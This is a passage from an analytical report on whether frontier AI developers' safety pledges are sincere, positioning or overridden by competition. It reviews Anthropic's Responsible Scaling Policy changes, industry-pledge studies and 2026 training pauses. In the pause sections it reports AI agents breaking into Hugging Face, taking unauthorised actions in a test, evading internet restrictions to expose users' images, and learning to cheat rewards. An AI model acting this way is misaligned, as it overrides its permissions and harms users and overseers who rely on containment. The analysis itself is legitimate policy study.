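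The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small startups, but they protect medium-sized rivals less. Kahn cites Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in August. The SB 53 threshold is less than 1% of that, so a company could pass it while still much smaller than Anthropic. This hardly matters for publishing a protocol, which is cheap, but mandatory testing would cost more. Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval at what he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers.

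Developers of open models have a further reason to worry. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) argues that mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation could severely restrict open models without a formal ban. Amodei himself says it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models, so they might well fail a test that is the same for everyone. Failing would be unfair to their developers only if the test overstated the danger.

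In July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Amodei opposed it. He acknowledged on Anthropic's website that the ban would protect US AI companies from competition, and said it would do nothing about the dangers that concerned him. If Anthropic were seeking capture, as his accusers claim, it would have had good reason to support the ban, or at least to stay silent.

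A rule can benefit an incumbent and still be a good rule. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do. The public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The charge of self-interest also applies to those who make it. Axios noted that Sacks and other members of the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley. Investors in AI can gain from light regulation, just as a leading developer can gain from strict rules. The wording of the bills a company drafts, including the federal one that leaked from Anthropic, is better evidence of what it wants than what either side says about its motives.

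### Danger talk as advertising

Another suspicion is that warnings help sell the product. If a chief executive says that a model could break into a bank, customers and investors may conclude that it could also do a great deal of useful work. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). That estimate and the warnings both depend on the claim that AI will soon be able to do an enormous range of things.

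Baker's complaint was almost the reverse. He blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. If he is right, warning of danger is bad advertising, at least to the general public. The two complaints are compatible if the warnings impress Anthropic's investors and corporate customers while the public's hostility hurts the industry as a whole, although opposition to data centres would hurt Anthropic too, since it needs them.

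Amodei denied that he or any other executive was the main cause of the hostility. Ma reports that he blamed a "crisis of trust" in which people suspect that companies and governments are always looking for new ways to cheat them. He wrote that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only deepen the suspicion, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. In the meantime, he said, he would be honest about the risks. He thought this was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and possibly better.

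That last remark weakens one defence of Amodei's sincerity. If talking openly about danger doesn't hurt Anthropic's public standing, his candour can't show that he is making a sacrifice.

Still, warnings can hurt a company in ways that ordinary advertising doesn't. Officials who believe them may restrict the product, and Kahn mentions that the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. Events have also confirmed some of the warnings about hacking. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. It is hard to dismiss the cybersecurity warnings as sales talk when a company pauses training over such an incident, though this doesn't vindicate predictions of a much larger catastrophe.

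### A critic who grants the sincerity

Karpf's main argument allows for sincere belief. Responding to Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Karpf wrote that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf thinks Anthropic would benefit from all three of the essay's proposals: embedded evaluators, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. The government would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they ever hinder Anthropic.

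Karpf goes into most detail on the evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, he argues, the money will come from funders with a deep stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

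Karpf is right that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem of pay. He is closer to Amodei on compulsion than he suggests, since Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer. Until governments do, Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access at any time.

His claim that all the proposals favour Anthropic is less certain, because much depends on how a slowdown would work. Anthropic would keep its lead if every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, but would lose it if governments capped capabilities, because rivals could keep improving until they reached the cap. Amodei's August post describes something like a cap, which would be an odd thing for the leading company to want if it cared only about staying ahead.

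### Pledges in other industries

Frontier developers have made public promises for only a few years, but researchers have followed pledges in older industries long enough to see the results. An early example is Responsible Care, a programme the chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989 after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no emissions targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

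In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the results using emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's reported emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

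Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in some of their models members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying the programme had done harm. Over the decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A chemical company that advertised its membership in the 1990s therefore gave the public no reason to expect faster progress from it than from a non-member.

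King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. They contrasted the programme with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had since replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure and impartial checks.

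A more recent pledge looks more like a manifesto. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) asked whether this was a commitment or public relations, and read more than 600 documents covering the next two years from the 128 US public companies that had signed.

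Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. None of the companies tied directors' pay to the treatment of employees or other groups. Shareholders of 26 companies proposed measures to implement the statement, and all 26 opposed them. The two researchers had also asked each signatory company who had approved the decision to sign. Only about 30% replied, but 47 of those 48 companies said their boards had not approved it, the researchers reported in The Wall Street Journal (2020). Chief executives normally take a major change of direction to the board.

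*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other firms, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability and other financial traits, and counted the penalties that federal agencies imposed in 2018 and 2020. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a regulation. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones, and it did not shrink after they signed.

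*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion, calling a signature an "informative, if fuzzy" signal. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A commercial rating service also scored them higher on their environmental and social record, both when they signed and in later years. Dammann and Lawrence argue that insincere chief executives have more reason not to sign, because they are more likely to be caught acting against the statement later.

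The disagreement is largely about measurement. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found high ratings for the signatories, but they cite evidence that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses more than how it behaves. A withdrawal from Russia is much harder to fake, so it is the best evidence in the pledge's favour, though the effect was small. Together, the studies justify low expectations of a pledge that is vague, shared by many companies and unenforced. An industry open letter fits that description fairly well, but Amodei's promise to admit evaluators fits it less well because it is much more specific.

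### Beliefs that suit the business

The main objection to the positioning view is that a belief can suit a company and still be sincere. People who think powerful models are dangerous will tend to found a company that keeps its weights private and sells to cautious customers, while people who distrust concentrated power will tend to give their models away. Outsiders would see a match between belief and business in both cases, though neither founder would have shaped a belief to fit the market.

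Positioning explains some leaders' professed beliefs better than others'. Amodei was working on AI risk years before Anthropic existed and could benefit from it. Huang had run a chip company for decades before anyone argued about open-weight language models, so his business cannot have grown out of his views on them. He may also be sincere, but the order of events is not evidence of it.

Better evidence would come from cases where a leader's beliefs conflict with the company's interests. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China is one, since Amodei says it cost significant short-term revenue, although it also pleases politicians who are tough on China. Future changes in which company leads would be more revealing. Meta currently has an incentive to favour open models because it is trying to catch up. If it took the lead and still published the weights of its best model,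 that would be hard to explain as positioning. A ceiling on the best models hurts Anthropic while it leads but would help it if it fell behind, so Amodei's calls for restraint are more persuasive now than they would be from a company in third place.

Researchers could also repeat Bebchuk and Tallarita's exercise on AI companies by checking whether a professed belief appears in the documents that govern directors' duties and pay. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least written their missions into their legal structures, which is more than most of the Roundtable's signatories did. Internal messages disclosed in lawsuits would help as well, particularly those in which executives discuss a danger with no outside audience in mind.

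## The view that competition overrides sincere safety promises

Even chief executives who mean their safety promises have to decide what to do when a model turns out to be dangerous before its safeguards are ready. If one company holds its model back and the others don't, it loses customers and perhaps researchers to them, while the public is hardly any safer, since the rivals' models carry the same dangers. People who think competition overrides sincere promises expect companies to keep them while they are easy to keep, and to drop or rewrite them once they threaten a company's position.

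### Why a sincere company might not stop alone

This view treats competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. If one slows down, the other wins the market by racing. If one races, the other has to race to keep up. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, even if both would prefer that both slow down.

People inside the companies describe their situation in much the same way. Amodei warned in September that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's dangers worse. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed July's petition, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" that companies must coordinate to slow. Even Altman, who had long favoured speed, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI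 development".

A company that considers itself careful has a further reason not to stop. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping while rivals continue would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so a company could be very frightened of AI and still be right to keep building it. The 60% estimate is the weak point, because every company can find reasons to think its rivals are reckless.

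In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By that condition, Anthropic would stop only if it no longer believed AI could be built safely at all, so one dangerous model would not be enough.

Under competitive pressure, a company that is sincere about safety and one that is not will often behave alike. They should behave differently when slowing down would put them at less of a disadvantage, either because their rivals are slowing down too or because a law binds them all. A company whose leaders are really afraid will then slow down, while one that only talks about danger will find a new reason to carry on.

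### The selection argument

A stronger argument does not depend on what chief executives choose. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it, and they want a return. A developer that might shelve a finished model for reasons of conscience is a worse investment, so money and chips go to the developers least likely to hold back. Competitors replace any developer that holds back for long. After a few rounds of this, every company still at the frontier behaves like an ordinary profit-maximiser, whatever its founders believed.

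The usual example of this view is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but Microsoft and the staff could take away nearly everything that made the company worth controlling. If such cases are typical, safety frameworks and unusual share structures survive only because they haven't yet required companies to give up much.

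But selection works quickly only where there are many competitors and the weak ones soon fail. There are few frontier developers, and some are very rich. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company with that much money can lose weeks, and probably months, without dropping out of the race. Investors limit how much a developer can sacrifice for safety, but the limit may be fairly loose.

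The argument also needs a definition of profit-maximising that some company could fail to meet. If its supporters explain every act of restraint as good marketing, no evidence could count against the argument. One testable version is that investors punish a developer when it announces a real sacrifice.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The pause commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example in support of the competition view, because Anthropic made it early and in writing, and later withdrew it.

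The 2023 policy grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to complete them once it had a better idea of what more capable models could do, as it explained when it revised the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

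A footnote qualified this promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how this qualification changed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

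Hardly any company would count as the kind of bad actor described in the 2023 footnote. But in an ordinary commercial race, a rival with weaker safeguards will often be near a threshold, so from the second version onwards the pause commitment depended on what competitors did. Many people still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic did carry out the part of the policy it had defined in detail. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. It later said it had managed this alone and at a reasonable cost.

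### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, before its models had reached the higher safety levels. The new version removed the predefined safety levels and the language that implied a pause. It specifies safeguards only for the next step up in capability. Several former commitments, including protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

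Anthropic also loosened its rule on models that do AI research. The old policy required the company to produce an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Even then, the affirmative case is no longer required, although Anthropic recommends something similar to the industry. Seven months later, Amodei gave AI's growing role in its own development as a main reason to slow down.

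Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and committed to keeping them regardless of what its rivals do. It also kept an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the pause. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company decided to proceed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. If Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger its rivals already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

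Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise its safeguards only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

Some of Anthropic's reasons would apply even to a company with no competitors. Its tests were less decisive than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

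The rest of Anthropic's case nearly restates the competition view. According to the policy, if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Governments had not stepped in, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a US research institute, called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

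Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral pauses. Williams and Freund report that he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Companies seldom volunteer that they would not keep a safety promise if their competitors did not, so this is strong evidence that competition weakened the commitment.

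Anthropic may still have been wrong about the consequences of falling behind. Amodei himself says that his race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic has to race at all, since it could set an example from second place. Second place may still be a good position for safety research, but a pause long enough to put Anthropic several generations behind would leave its researchers studying obsolete models.

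### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the danger it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and say so openly, which they preferred. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, though Anthropic still writes them and decides what to redact.

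They also thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses attracts attention and may push governments to act, while a company that admits to a serious risk in a report and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

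Other critics dispute that the old commitment was only "implied", and some now trust Anthropic's promises less. Anthropic replies that it always planned to revise the policy as it learned. It did withdraw the commitment openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But this makes little difference to anyone who had relied on the promise, because a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic gave it up as that time approached.

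Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it was then doing. Anthropic could still answer that criticism, and later that year Amodei proposed a federal regulator and slower progress. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a "high-risk" system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The wording does not commit OpenAI to lowering its requirements. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's second footnote in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released the system, whereas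 Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to cross a threshold.

Such a clause follows from the prisoner's dilemma. A company that will keep its safeguards only while others do the same need not fear that a careless rival will exploit its caution. But the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak protections, a second may relax its rules in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Open-weight models make this more likely, since their developers cannot enforce safeguards after release.

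Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided that it can do so at a similar cost. The promise therefore doesn't cover safeguards that would be much more expensive for Anthropic.

### Pauses after something went wrong

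OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in the second half of 2026, some of it more than once, which suggests that competition does not always override safety promises.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced in August; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities |
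| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks, announced around the start of September | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent got past its internet restrictions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
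| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced in November | Safeguards had to catch up |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies linked their incidents to this training, because a model can learn to get the reward by cheating or attacking other systems. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

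In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company needed time to bring its monitoring and containment up to standard. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued in the meantime. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

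The Astra case also tests a written rule, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models over hacking risks, and contrasted this with Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, and OpenAI had slowed down to build them.

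*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web had reported in August that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Depending on when the pause began, Anthropic may already have been holding back some training when it said this. If so, its statement made it look less cautious than it was.

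OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent working on a search task found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, exposing users' images. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI also suspended use of its most capable models with tools. The company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

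These pauses show that competition doesn't always override safety, but they are weaker evidence that the companies acted out of conscience. A company whose agents break into strangers' computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly new laws, so even a purely selfish company would have reason to stop and repair its systems. The two companies also stopped some of their work in the same season, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone.

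The government had also shown that it would step in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Neither case is evidence about the companies' willingness to hold back, because neither company had a choice. But these interventions may help explain the voluntary pauses that followed, since a company that expects officials to stop its next model loses less by pausing first.

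Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that he welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A pause that a company invents after an accident can't be predicted from its published rules, and outsiders can hardly check what the company stopped.

### A delay without an incident

When the summer's pauses became public, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many people believe works at OpenAI, wrote on X, "Next time let's do it proactively". On 30 November, Amodei announced a proactive six-week delay to pretraining at Anthropic. He wrote that it was not a response to a security or safety incident, or to a credible concern that one had happened. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay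 if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

He also announced that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those 100 are about 2% of the roughly 5,600 Anthropic employees listed on LinkedIn in July, but a larger share of the people who build its models, who are much harder to replace.

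The release pause may well hurt Anthropic more than the delay to pretraining. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. While it lasts, rivals can sell newer models and Anthropic cannot. But Anthropic can still use unreleased models itself, including to speed up its research. To limit such use, the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, as Lotz (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

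Outsiders must rely on Anthropic's own account for much of this. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that faking a pause so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is a reasonable argument against outright deception, but a weaker one against the possibility that Anthropic was describing a planned gap between training runs as a sacrifice. Dearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If he is right, Anthropic could delay by six weeks without losing ground to its closest rival.

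Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This counts against the version of the selection argument in which investors punish restraint, unless they thought the delay would cost little. It also makes the delay a weaker signal of sincerity, since it caused no visible fall in Anthropic's share price. The rise may have had other causes. Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic also published the news eleven days after its listing, when it had already collected the $81 billion.

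### How much time the delay buys

The benefit to everyone else has to be estimated separately from what Anthropic loses. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate of that benefit from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

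The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research continues. Staff can keep looking for better methods with existing models and use what they learn when pretraining begins. By this estimate, a 42-day delay postpones the danger by about 6% of that time, or roughly two and a half days. Research has also sped up. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

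The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI research becomes automated. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

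Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's 37 days are about a tenth of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step and wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

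Anthropic could lose customers to a rival's newer model during a delay, even if the delay barely changes when some company builds a dangerous one. But research that continues during the delay limits the commercial damage as well as the safety benefit, and the estimate suggests that much of it continues.

### What the companies ask for together

If leaders are sincere but afraid to act alone, they should want limits that apply to every company. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would raise the limit as they became more confident in their safety methods. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards would prevent more cautious companies from falling behind.

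凤凰网 noted that the proposal does not mention government involvement. OpenAI suggested that the limit could be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories. A company loses nothing by asking for a limit that nobody can yet measure or enforce. Amodei's proposals are more specific, and a legislature could act on them.

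### Which promises held, and at what price

Anthropic's most ambitious promise, made in 2023, was to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It qualified this promise as competition increased and withdrew it before the higher safety levels came into force. At the same time, it dropped its commitment to make an affirmative safety case for models that automate research. On the competition view, a company cannot keep such promises alone, and Anthropic more or less agrees.

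Companies have been better at keeping promises that require smaller sacrifices. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost, and it has begun to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models, although doing so slowed the release and required extra computing power. It tightened its safeguards when it could have argued that its rivals' models were just as dangerous and invoked its right to "adjust".

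Anthropic's November delay belongs on neither list because no earlier promise required it. In February, the company dropped its 2023 written commitment to pause, but it then held back training twice in the same year, so dropping the commitment did not mean that it would never slow down. Competition seems to have determined what Anthropic would guarantee, while leaving it room to hold back for a few weeks at a time.

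Neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost, so the size of these sacrifices is uncertain. January will be a better test of the competition view. If Anthropic finds its safeguards inadequate and extends the delay by several months while OpenAI trains its next model, it will have made a sacrifice that no frontier developer could make if that view were right.

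## How to test the three views, and what company scorecards show

Anthropic's November delay is one act by one company, and each of the three views can explain it in hindsight. A proper test needs to cover several companies whose leaders profess different degrees of concern, and kinds of conduct on which the views' predictions differ.

The most important features of a precaution here are its cost to the company and how easily outsiders can see it. The table shows what each view predicts for companies that profess great concern about AI's dangers, compared with those that profess little.

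| View | Cheap, visible precautions | Cheap precautions that are hard to see | Precautions that could cost a company its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs guide conduct | More | More | More |
| Beliefs are positioning | More | No difference | No difference |
| Competition overrides sincere beliefs | More | More | No difference |

Under all three views, a company that talks about danger would publish a safety framework, so the existence of Anthropic's framework doesn't help us choose between them. Expensive precautions distinguish the first view from the other two. Cheap precautions that are hard to see, such as careful testing of a model that only staff will use, distinguish positioning from competition, because a company that only wants to look careful has no reason to take them. Outsiders seldom learn about these hidden precautions except from auditors, lawsuits and former employees.

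### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. A costly signal is an act or binding promise that an insincere company would lose too much by copying. It has to take more from an insincere company than from a sincere one. High spending alone doesn't meet this condition, since a company can spend a fortune on advertising whether or not it means what the advertisements say. Giving outside auditors the power to stop a training run would meet it, because a company that intends to carry on after the auditors find a danger gives up much more than one that would have stopped anyway.

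CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. It defines a costly signal a little more loosely, as a statement or action that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down. CSET describes four ways to send such a signal.

A company ties its hands when it makes a promise in front of an audience that will punish it for breaking its word. Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment was a signal of this kind, but the punishment for withdrawing it turned out to be bearable, since the withdrawal did not prevent a record share sale nine months later. Sunk costs are paid upfront, as when a company builds a testing facility, while installment costs fall due later. OpenAI's new monitoring is roughly an installment cost, because OpenAI pays for the extra computing as long as the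 monitoring runs. Reducible costs are also paid upfront, but the company can earn them back. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. Reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company with no interest in safety might make the same investment for the return.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A delay that looks very expensive to an official may have suited a company whose product wasn't ready.

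Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives a stricter account, arguing that a declaration of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent. It does so only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave better than those that do not, which outsiders have to establish separately. Rosenstock also points out that a company can send a signal that requires little sacrifice without changing its behaviour much, but one that requires a large sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. If the competition view is right, companies are least able to send the most informative signals, and outsiders may wait a long time to see one.

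### The release of Claude that Anthropic put off

CSET's best-known example of a costly signal from a company is Anthropic's delayed release of its first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a working version in 2022 but did not release Claude until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's researchers, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. They classed the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost. They were less impressed by the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4.

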